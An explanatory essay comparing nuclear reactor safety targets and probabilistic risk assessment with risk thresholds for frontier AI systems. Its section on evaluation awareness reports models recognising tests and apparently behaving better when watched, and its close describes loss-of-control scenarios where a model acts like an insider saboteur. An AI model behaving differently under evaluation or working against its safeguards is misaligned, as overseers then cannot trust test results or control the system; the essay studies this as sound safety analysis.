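# Checking numerical safety targets: what nuclear power had and what frontier AI lacks

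## What it takes to check a numerical safety target

A numerical safety target is a stated upper limit on how often a harmful event may occur. In the best-known example, US regulators hold that a nuclear reactor's core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A target like this lets a regulator compare plants and tell the public how much danger it has agreed to accept on their behalf. But an event this rare almost never appears in a plant's record, so nobody can tell from the record whether the plant complies.

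Nuclear engineers got around the problem by breaking the rare accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, then multiplying the probabilities of those failures to estimate the probability of the accident. The work took decades and depended on conditions the industry happened to have, such as plant designs that stay fixed for years and pumps and valves with long service records. Some researchers now want similar numerical limits for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Whether the nuclear method would work for them depends on what made it work for reactors, and on how well it worked there.

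### The 1986 safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required American regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. For two decades they defined it without a number. They assumed certain bad accidents, made pessimistic guesses about the consequences, and required plants to handle them. Until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nobody had a method for quantifying the remaining risk.

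In 1973, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested that a serious accident should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025. By "serious" they meant an accident that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules on where to build reactors. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the agency, proposed the same figure but took "serious" to mean comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Because the definitions differed, these were two different targets.

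The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted part of a reactor core, gave the idea political weight. A presidential commission told the NRC to spell out its safety philosophy. The advisory committee drew up trial goals in 1980. The NRC published a draft in 1982 and a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and its commissioners issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

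It has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

Two numerical health objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. The Commission thought this ratio low enough that people living nearby would have "no special concern due to the plant's proximity".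 It added that a plant above 0.1 percent would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk.

The Commission also proposed that its staff further examine a general performance guideline under which the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material should stay below one in a million per reactor-year.

White (2024) converts 0.1 percent into a frequency by multiplying it by the background risk in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a policy group that promotes advanced reactors. The NRC takes the background risk of accidental death to be 5 in 10,000 a year, so the prompt-death objective is 5 in 10 million a year. It takes the background risk of fatal cancer to be 2 in 1,000 a year, so the cancer objective is 2 in a million a year.

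Those background figures come from research on the leading causes of death in the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of the accident total. White puts accidental deaths at 6.8 in 10,000 for 2022, up largely because of drug overdoses, and cancer deaths at 1.4 in 1,000. If the NRC recalculated every year, it would now allow reactors about a third more risk of prompt death and 30 percent less risk of cancer, even though nothing had changed at any plant. The agency has kept the old round numbers, which seems sensible, but it means that even the target contains an estimate.

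In the policy statement, the Commission told readers to treat the objectives as "aiming points", because the methods for estimating risk were still uncertain and the data had gaps. It named physical processes that engineers understood poorly because there had been too few severe accidents to learn from, including how a melting core behaves and whether the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) would hold. In 1987 the advisory committee wrote more bluntly of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

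The United States adopted its numerical safety goals before it had the means to check them. The committee thought the goals could still be useful. It argued that regulators and industry would make more consistent decisions with the goals and the calculations than without them, provided the rules left a margin for what the calculations missed. That is a reasonable argument for having a yardstick, but it doesn't justify claiming that a particular plant has met the goal.

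### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

The one-in-10,000 figure that people usually quote as the American safety goal is not one of the 1986 goals, and it got its present role indirectly.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of the smaller events that lead to it. Outside the United States, most people call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Analysts divide the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, which is the number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel is badly damaged. Level 2 follows the accident from core damage to a release from the containment. Level 3 follows the release over the surrounding land and estimates deaths.

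The health objectives are about deaths, so checking them directly means doing a Level 3 analysis for each plant, with its own weather and nearby population, and keeping the whole model up to date. White says regulators turned to simpler stand-ins because of this burden. In 1996 the advisory committee likewise called sole reliance on the health objectives impractical for routine decisions about individual plants.

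Both drafts of the policy, in 1982 and 1983, already contained the natural stand-in, a limit of one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The Commission removed the limit from the final version and wrote instead that it would pursue "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant. In 1990 it brought the figure back in a memorandum to staff, as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

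The Commission had never defined "large release" in its large-release guideline, and the staff spent years trying to. In 1993 they reported that every definition they tried, combined with a frequency of one in a million, gave a limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission let them stop trying. In 1997 the staff proposed two measures that operating reactors have used since: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release (one that escapes before the people nearby can get away) less than once in 100,000. The staff later asked to add both to the policy statement, but the Commission declined in 2001, and the statement's wording has not changed since 1986.

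If core damage occurs at the stand-in rate of 1 in 10,000, and one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, such releases occur at 1 in 100,000. The prompt-death objective for a person within a mile is 5 in 10 million, one-twentieth of that. Meeting the stand-in therefore meets the objective as long as a large early release would kill the average near neighbour no more than one time in twenty. The NRC staff set out their own derivation in an appendix to *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, published in 2007.

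Each link in this chain depends on the type of reactor. White stresses that the assumptions behind the stand-ins apply to conventional large light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that makes up the American fleet. A reactor with a different fuel might not have a "core damage" event in the same sense, and the one-in-ten and one-in-twenty figures would need a different basis.

Other countries use different numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical bodies. A common benchmark for core damage is one in 100,000 reactor-years, and several countries ask for that from new plants while accepting one in 10,000 from old ones. The Dutch regulator sets a limit of one in a million, while the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure. The figures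 differ by up to a hundredfold among countries with broadly similar reactors, which suggests that the choice of number depends a good deal on national habit.

It also partly reflects what engineers thought they could demonstrate. When the advisory committee proposed its trial goals in 1980, it doubted that anyone could show with great confidence a melt frequency much below one in 10,000, because earthquakes and other events can cause several failures at once. For that reason, it wanted a separate limit on what escapes after a melt.

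### Why waiting does not work

Why not just count accidents? The statistics are simple enough to do in full.

Suppose core damage occurs at a constant average rate of λ per reactor-year, and that one accident makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing no accident in N reactor-years is then e^(−λN). Now suppose the record is in fact clean. A low rate explains a clean record easily and a high rate explains it badly. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

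e^(−λN) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λN = 2.996, so with no events in N years, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate λ is about 3/N.

Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A fleet of 100 reactors would need 300 years to reach one in 10,000 and 30,000 years to reach one in a million. If a single accident occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and reaching one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 reactor-years.

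Reactor fleets that meet the target can fail the test, too. A fleet with an accident rate of exactly one in 10,000 reactor-years would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A fleet ten times safer would still have an accident, and so fail, about one time in four.

Operating experience can show that a fleet is badly missing its target long before it can confirm that a fleet is meeting it. If the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, ten times the target, the fleet would have about three accidents in its first 3,000 reactor-years. If the reactors met the target, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be about four in a thousand. Both kinds of inference assume that the reactors are similar enough for an accident-free year at one to count as evidence about the rest, and that they do not change much while the evidence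 accumulates.

### Building the number from parts

Engineers could not measure the total directly, so they estimated its parts. An initiating event is the first disturbance in an accident sequence, such as loss of power from the grid. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each safety system that should respond, according to whether that system works, until every path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

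Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and its backup power fails to start one time in 500. If losing both means core damage, the chance of core damage by this path is 1/20 × 1/500, or one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Both rates can be checked without observing the accident. A fleet of 100 such plants loses grid power about five times a year, so ordinary records provide the first rate, and testing provides the second. By the 3/N rule, 1,500 starts without a failure would show that the backup fails less than one time in 500, and a fleet that tests every plant's backup monthly reaches 1,500 starts in fifteen months.

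Multiplying the two failure probabilities replaces a question that would take 300 years to answer with two that take about a year each. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and one flood could take out both the power line and the backup. The total also covers only the paths to failure that somebody thought to include.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People call a numerical target checkable for three different reasons, and when two people disagree about whether a target "can be verified", they are often relying on different reasons.

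A target's inputs can be checked if someone can measure the quantities that go into the calculation, as operators can with the backup generator. Its model can be checked if people other than its makers can go through the calculation, see which sequences of events it includes, and dispute the assumptions. Its total can be checked if experience could contradict the final figure.

Reviewers can often examine a risk model even when they cannot check its total against experience. The cancer objective is the clearest case. If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 100 of them, or 2 in 1,000, die of cancer each year from other causes, and chance alone moves that figure up or down by ten or so. The objective allows the plant to add 0.1 of a death a year. The plant could cause ten times that many deaths, and a count of local deaths would not reveal it. Reviewers can still examine the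 model, and much of what goes into it is based on measurement.

An important input can also be hard to quantify. When the Commission reviewed the policy in 1990, all its members agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety. They also accepted that nobody could quantify it the way they quantified the other objectives, and told the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

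The large-release guideline had a more basic defect because it didn't say what counted as large. A target needs a definite event before any of the three senses applies to it. Without one, nobody can measure the event's inputs, and total experience can't contradict the target. The NRC staff worked on a definition for years and then gave up.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. "Model" alone means just the trained weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Whether an assessment covers the model or the system matters for the same reason that it matters whether a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers a pump or the plant around it.

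Safety rules for frontier AI use two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers required safeguards, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, such as a maximum yearly chance that the system contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. Only a risk threshold is a numerical target of the kind used in nuclear power.

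A capability threshold is only loosely analogous to core damage frequency. Both mark a point partway to harm, but core damage frequency is a rate, which two further multiplications turn into a risk of death. A capability threshold describes what a model can do and contains no rate, so it cannot be converted into a risk of death in the same way.

To get from one to the other, an analyst would need several more quantities, including how many people try to cause the harm each year, how much using an AI system increases each person's chance of causing it (the uplift), and how often the safeguards fail to stop them. If, to use invented values, a thousand people try each year, the system raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and the safeguards stop nine in ten from getting any help, then the system adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If only ten people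 try, it adds one every 5,000 years. That difference comes entirely from the number of would-be attackers, and there is no record of that number comparable to a maintenance log.

Waiting for a track record works no better for AI than for reactors, and it is less clear what to count. If a single system runs for two years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its rate is 3/2, or one and a half catastrophes a year. Counting conversations instead of years makes the risk look much lower. A billion harmless conversations give an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion conversations, but if users hold a billion conversations a week, that bound still allows three catastrophes a week.

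## Fixing the system to be assessed

An accident rate means little until someone specifies the condition the plant is in. The plant in the earlier example loses grid power once in 20 years. Its core damage frequency by this path is one in 10,000 per reactor-year while its backup generator is in service, and one in 20 while the generator is being repaired. Similarly, five years of generator tests without a failure count towards today's estimate only if the plant still has much the same generator and starts it in much the same way.

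### How the rules hold a reactor still

In the United States, an operating licence covers one particular plant. It is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and the accidents it must withstand. The operator must keep this report up to date. The licence also contains technical specifications, which are operating limits that set out which safety equipment must work in each operating state, how often the crew must test it, and how long the plant may keep running when some of it fails. For example, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators has commonly had 72 hours to repair it or start shutting down.

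Operators still change their plants all the time, replacing pumps, rewriting procedures and installing new control equipment. Under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, they may make a change without prior approval if it leaves the technical specifications untouched and passes a list of tests. One test is that the change must not raise the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis by more than a minimal amount. If a change does not meet these conditions, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and wait for approval. So although a reactor changes over its life, there is a written record of its state at any given date, and someone is accountable for each change.

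A PRA has to reflect these changes. In its guidance, the NRC asks for a model of the plant "as built and as operated", which may differ from the plant on the drawings. The crew may keep a valve closed that the designers meant to stay open, or need longer for a manual step than the procedure allows. The newest reactors have a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, and their operators must upgrade the PRA every four years until the plant closes. No general rule requires operators of older plants to keep a PRA, but they need a current one when they want to use its results to justify a change.

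### What the description of a plant leaves out

The Commission originally meant the 1986 goals for judging its regulations as a whole, and ruled out enforcing them plant by plant. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations to the commissioners, describes how this changed. Once the staff began using risk estimates to rule on changes at particular plants, they needed limits for each plant, and they took them from the goals.

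The change exposed how much American reactors differ. In a 1997 letter attached to the paper, the advisory committee observed that the regulations allow many ways to design and run a plant, so licensed plants vary in risk. The NRC's chairman noted the same year that several plants had missed the one-in-10,000 figure in their own operators' examinations. Pooling the whole fleet's experience is therefore only roughly justified.

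Even a well-kept PRA leaves out aspects of the plant it describes. In 1996 the committee gave two examples: organisational factors and the actual layout of components. Layout matters in a fire or a flood because two pumps on separate branches of a fault tree may be in the same room.

Risk also changes from week to week. A reactor still carries risk after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat and crews take safety equipment apart during shutdowns. In a pressurised water reactor, the more common type in the United States, they sometimes drain the cooling system until water stands halfway up the main pipes, so that they can work on the steam generators. Engineers call this mid-loop operation. With so little water, the cooling pumps can draw in air and fail, and the remaining water heats up quickly if they stop. In March 1990 a reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was in this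 state, with one of its two emergency generators out for maintenance, when a truck hit a support in the switchyard and cut off the grid supply. The other generator started and then stopped. The cooling pumps had no power for 36 minutes, but the fuel was not damaged.

An annual average can hide a period like this. The committee gave the example of a core damage frequency of one in 100 per reactor-year that lasts for a day. That day adds 1/100 × 1/365, or about 2.7 in 100,000, to the year's chance of core damage. If the plant runs at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the rest of the year, the total is about 7.7 in 100,000, which is within the target of 10 in 100,000. But during that day, the plant's risk is 200 times its usual level and 100 times the target.

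The average counts the bad day only if the analysts included it, and a PRA that covers only full-power operation leaves out any bad day during shutdown. In 1997 the committee thought engineers still understood shutdown risk too poorly to tell which health objective would be binding in those conditions. Callan's staff considered a separate numerical goal for temporary configurations. They recorded concerns that it would be hard to enforce during shutdowns and would restrict operators too much, and made no recommendation. In 1999 the NRC amended its maintenance rule, and operators must now assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out of service. This is a sensible fix, but it relies on the crew knowing what state the plant is in.

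### Frozen weights in a changing system

In one respect, a frontier AI model is easier to hold fixed than a reactor. Its weights are stored in a file that a developer can freeze and copy exactly, and they don't rust or wear as reactor parts do.

But freezing a model's weights doesn't tell anyone how the model works. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that training fits the weights to data, so developers have no blueprint of the model's internal logic. An engineer can use a reactor's safety report to work out what happens when a pipe breaks, but nobody can read a model's weights and work out how it will respond to an unfamiliar request. Touzet and colleagues add that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

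The weights also do nothing by themselves, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) applies risk models to the whole system, including its tools and interfaces.

Two test scores from one day in September 2026 show how much the rest of the system can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

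The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fair comparison is along each row:

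| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the other. An assessor who measured this effect in one harness would have learned almost nothing about it in the other, so testing the settings one at a time is not enough.

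OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the likely cause. It reported that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize then ran Astra with similar features itself and also found a large gap.

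Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. For a safety assessment, the higher score seems the better guide, since customers and attackers will use the best harness they can get. But a better harness may be available in a year, even if the model's weights don't change. OpenAI updated the harness of its coding tool, Codex, alongside Astra.

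A model can also add new parts to the system under test during the test. In a third setup, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games.

The gap may be smaller on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, than on puzzle games. But a developer that sets a capability threshold has to choose a harness, and with a gap like Astra's, that choice could decide whether the model crosses the threshold.

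### How long the object lasts

American reactors start with a 40-year licence, which renewals can extend to 60 or 80 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then took the lead by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that pace, about 300 models would take the lead during a 40-year reactor licence.

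This exaggerates the turnover somewhat, because Epoch AI counts any gain as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a model that loses the lead usually stays in use. But individual companies also release models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July, six to ten weeks apart.

By the 3/N rule, seven weeks without a catastrophe show only that a system's catastrophe rate is below about 22 a year. A developer can show that the rate is lower only by counting the record of earlier models, which requires arguing that the new model is similar enough to them. Reactor engineers make that argument too, but they can identify the parts that stayed the same.

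### When the system can recognise the test

An engineer who starts a backup generator every month assumes that it will start the same way in a real blackout. Crews can make such tests misleading. If they lubricate a valve just before testing it, the valve passes, and nobody learns whether it would have worked after a month untouched. The NRC warned operators about this practice, known as preconditioning, in 1997. Inspectors can forbid crews from doing this, and the valve itself cannot distinguish a test from an emergency.

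Frontier AI models often recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. This is called evaluation awareness, and its plainest sign is a remark about testing in the model's written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs when Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, put it through scenarios designed to elicit scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These remarks give only a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

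Li and colleagues also asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. Tests produced 413 of the records and real use produced 333. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

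The researchers treat this as an upper limit, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers acknowledge nobody has tested. The records of real use come from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The choice of questions alone changed scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest models.

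Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for six models, a simple classifier trained on their internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in a similar way. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a possible test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

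These figures are not directly comparable because one counts written remarks, another measures skill at sorting records, and a third is based on inferring recognition from internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic checked whether it did in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing one of the internal representations linked to being tested. According to the company's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above that of the previous model, Opus 4.5, which was tested without suppression. Apollo ran preliminary tests on Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model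 often said it was aware of being tested. Apollo doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for this reason.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that models' awareness of being tested is not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. This awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

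Suppose a system gets through 3,000 tests without a failure. The 3/N rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its failure rate. Now suppose the model recognises 80 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 tests carry information about real use, so the limit weakens to one in 200. If the model recognises every test, there is no limit at all, however many tests the developer runs. The developer doesn't know which case applies, because somebody would first have to measure the share of tests the model recognises. Unlike with a generator, running more tests of the same kind won't help with this.

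### What AI developers have in place of configuration control

Developers have some partial equivalents of the nuclear rules, such as dated model names. Epoch AI's table lists a model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, for example, so two people can be sure they mean the same release. But a dated name doesn't specify the rest of the system, such as the reasoning effort. The table has separate entries for that model at four levels of reasoning effort, yet gives all four the same index score.

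Developers also publish a system card with each major release, reporting their tests of the model and its safeguards. The cards often argue by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier.

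Comparison is a reasonable method, and the NRC uses it when it judges a plant change by how much the change adds to risk. It works fairly well for capabilities. If a stronger model could not help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either, provided that both had equally good tools. It works less well for behaviour, because a less capable model can still be less obedient. The NRC also starts from a numerical estimate of the plant's risk, whereas an increase in risk can't be added to a baseline described only as "very low".

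The cards change after publication. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a change log within two days. Most of the entries correct the document, but one notes that the earlier text had described the "initial version" of a set of safeguards, which suggests that the system itself was already changing.

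AI has no settled rule like 10 CFR 50.59 for the period after release, when much of the change happens. A customer who connects a model to a company database changes the system but doesn't have to ask anyone to reassess it. Developers could borrow from technical specifications by stating that an assessment holds only with certain safeguards switched on, certain tools connected and a certain limit on how long the model may work alone, and by reassessing when any of these change. A company that runs the model on its own servers could enforce some of these conditions.

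An assessor could not fix the system to be assessed for a model whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI lists several recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as available without restrictions. Their users can remove the safeguards and attach whatever tools they like. The assessor would have to estimate the risk of the most dangerous system anyone could build around the weights, including with tools that do not exist yet.

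## Listing the ways a system can fail

Once analysts have settled which plant they are assessing, they list everything that could start an accident there. They calculate the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of accident sequences, each of which begins with an initiating event on this list. If an event is missing, the total leaves out the accidents it could start, however likely they are.

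### How reactor analysts build the list

Analysts find the common events in operating records. American plants must report unplanned shutdowns and safety-system failures to the NRC, so there are decades of cases in which a turbine tripped or the grid went down. Records don't help with events that have never happened, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe of a commercial water-cooled reactor. To find these, engineers go through the plant one system at a time and work out what would follow if a valve stuck open or an electrical panel lost power. They then compare their list with the lists in earlier PRAs of similar plants. An analyst who forgets that a steam generator tube can burst will find that event in nearly every other PRA of a pressurised water reactor.

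The raw list is long, so analysts group events that need the same response from the safety systems. A model of failures inside the plant often has a few dozen groups.

The list stays manageable because the accidents all damage the fuel in the same way, by overheating it. Fuel overheats when it produces more heat than the coolant carries away. This happens when the reactor makes too much power, when there is too little water around the fuel, or when the water stops carrying the heat elsewhere. Shutting the reactor down deals only with the excess power, because the fuel still gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat in the first moments and needs cooling long afterwards. Every initiating event has to lead to one of these three conditions, so analysts can work backward from each condition to its possible causes.

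This also gives some protection against causes nobody thought of. In 2013 a swarm of jellyfish clogged the cooling-water intake of a reactor at Oskarshamn in Sweden, and the operators had to shut it down. An analyst who had never considered jellyfish would still have had "loss of cooling water" on the list. If the analyst estimated its frequency from records of all such losses, the estimate would already include some unusual causes. The protection fails when an unforeseen cause also disables the equipment that should respond, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

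### Why a missing sequence counts as zero

Completeness means that an assessment includes every important way the system can fail. Suppose a PRA lists forty accident sequences whose frequencies add up to 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, well below the target of 10 in 100,000. If the analysts missed one sequence with a frequency of 8 in 100,000, the plant's true figure is 12 in 100,000, above the target. The uncertainty range around the reported figure doesn't account for the missed sequence, because analysts calculate the range from their doubts about the forty sequences they listed.

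Early reactor regulation shows how a poor list of accidents misdirects effort. Regulators had required plants to survive certain accidents, notably the sudden break of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk. According to an Idaho National Laboratory report, *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), the study showed that regulators who work from a fixed set of accidents may overlook important ones and spend too much on others.

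The Reactor Safety Study also had gaps. A review group appointed by the NRC could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded in 1978 that nobody can make event trees and fault trees complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can only give good reasons for thinking that what is missing is small. They have since added much that early PRAs treated lightly or left out, such as fires. In some plants, fire turned out to contribute about as much risk as all internal failures combined.

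### The exclusion of sabotage

The Commission deliberately left one large category, sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, out of its 1986 goals because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". In the same passage, it described these risks as "very low" and promised to keep them so. It is hard to see how the Commission could know they were very low without a way to measure them. A later NRC paper on updating the policy statement still listed sabotage among the matters the goals do not address.

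Opponents of the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia, challenged this exclusion in court. In the plant's environmental statement, NRC staff had written that analysing sabotage was "beyond the state of the art of probabilistic risk assessment", but they judged that the extra risk fell within the uncertainties of the accident risks they had calculated. Judge Becker (1989) recounts the arguments in his opinion for the federal appeals court. The NRC's appeal board said that it knew of no principles for predicting sabotage as one predicts the next high tide. Steven Sholly, an expert for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, answered that there was some data to work with, since insiders had committed at least eleven acts of sabotage between 1971 and 1981.

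The court sided with the NRC. It held that the opponents should have proposed a workable method, and that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes a scientific judgment of this kind. Becker agreed with a dissenting colleague that leaving out the risk raised "serious concerns", but he would not order the agency to hold a hearing that had no standard to apply.

Sholly had a point about the initiating event. Eleven acts in a decade is more data than analysts have for large pipe breaks, and they put a frequency on those. The difficulty is in estimating whether the safeguards will then fail. In the earlier example, an analyst can multiply the rate of grid failures by the generator's one-in-500 chance of not starting, because a storm that brings down the power line normally has no effect on the generator. A saboteur who wants to melt the core will disable the generator too,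 which makes the one-in-500 figure irrelevant. Attackers also adapt, so if the operator puts a stronger lock on one building, they can choose another.

Regulators therefore handle reactor security without estimating how often attacks will happen. The NRC requires each plant to have a detailed security plan against attackers from outside and inside. It specifies an assumed attack, called the design basis threat, including the attackers' training, weapons and inside help. It also stages mock assaults to see whether the guards can stop such an attack. Regulators handled accidents in much the same way before 1975.

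The result depends on how strong an attacker the regulator assumes. *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, an article by reactor security critics at the Committee to Bridge the Gap, complained that the NRC's review after the attacks of September 11 had no timelines or specific goals and left open questions such as how large a threat to assume. The NRC strengthened the assumed threat in 2003 but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it went far enough.

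### What later work says about quantifying attacks

Smith and colleagues report that some groups are trying to estimate the likelihood of an attack, while others argue that this is infeasible and have developed methods that don't require an estimate. They think it is worth understanding how an attack would unfold even when nobody can say how likely it is.

Part of the list carries over from safety work. Smith and colleagues sort accident sequences by whether an adversary caused them, whether they involve computer systems, and whether they involve physical events. A truck that hits a transformer by accident and a truck that attackers drive into it fall into different categories, but the plant needs the same equipment to survive either. So a good safety analysis already shows which equipment the guards must protect. Theft of nuclear material needs a separate analysis, because the measures that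 prevent it differ from those that keep the core cool.

The most developed alternative they describe is RIMES, a method from Sandia National Laboratories. An ordinary risk analysis describes each scenario by its frequency and consequences. RIMES replaces frequency with the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so analysts don't have to guess how many people want to attack the plant. A manager can then start with attacks that are both easy and damaging, and make them harder. But because difficulty isn't a rate, analysts can't add it to a core damage frequency or compare it with a target of one in 10,000 per year.

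### Frontier AI has no single end state

The list of ways a reactor can fail consists mostly of accidents, and sabotage is one of the things it excludes. With frontier AI, much of what people fear is deliberate action. Jackson and colleagues' paper on AI risk models covers catastrophic misuse, in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The adversary in a misuse case is a person using the system, while in a loss-of-control case the model itself acts against its instructions. The model is then more like a saboteur on the staff, because it already has access and may have information about the safeguards.

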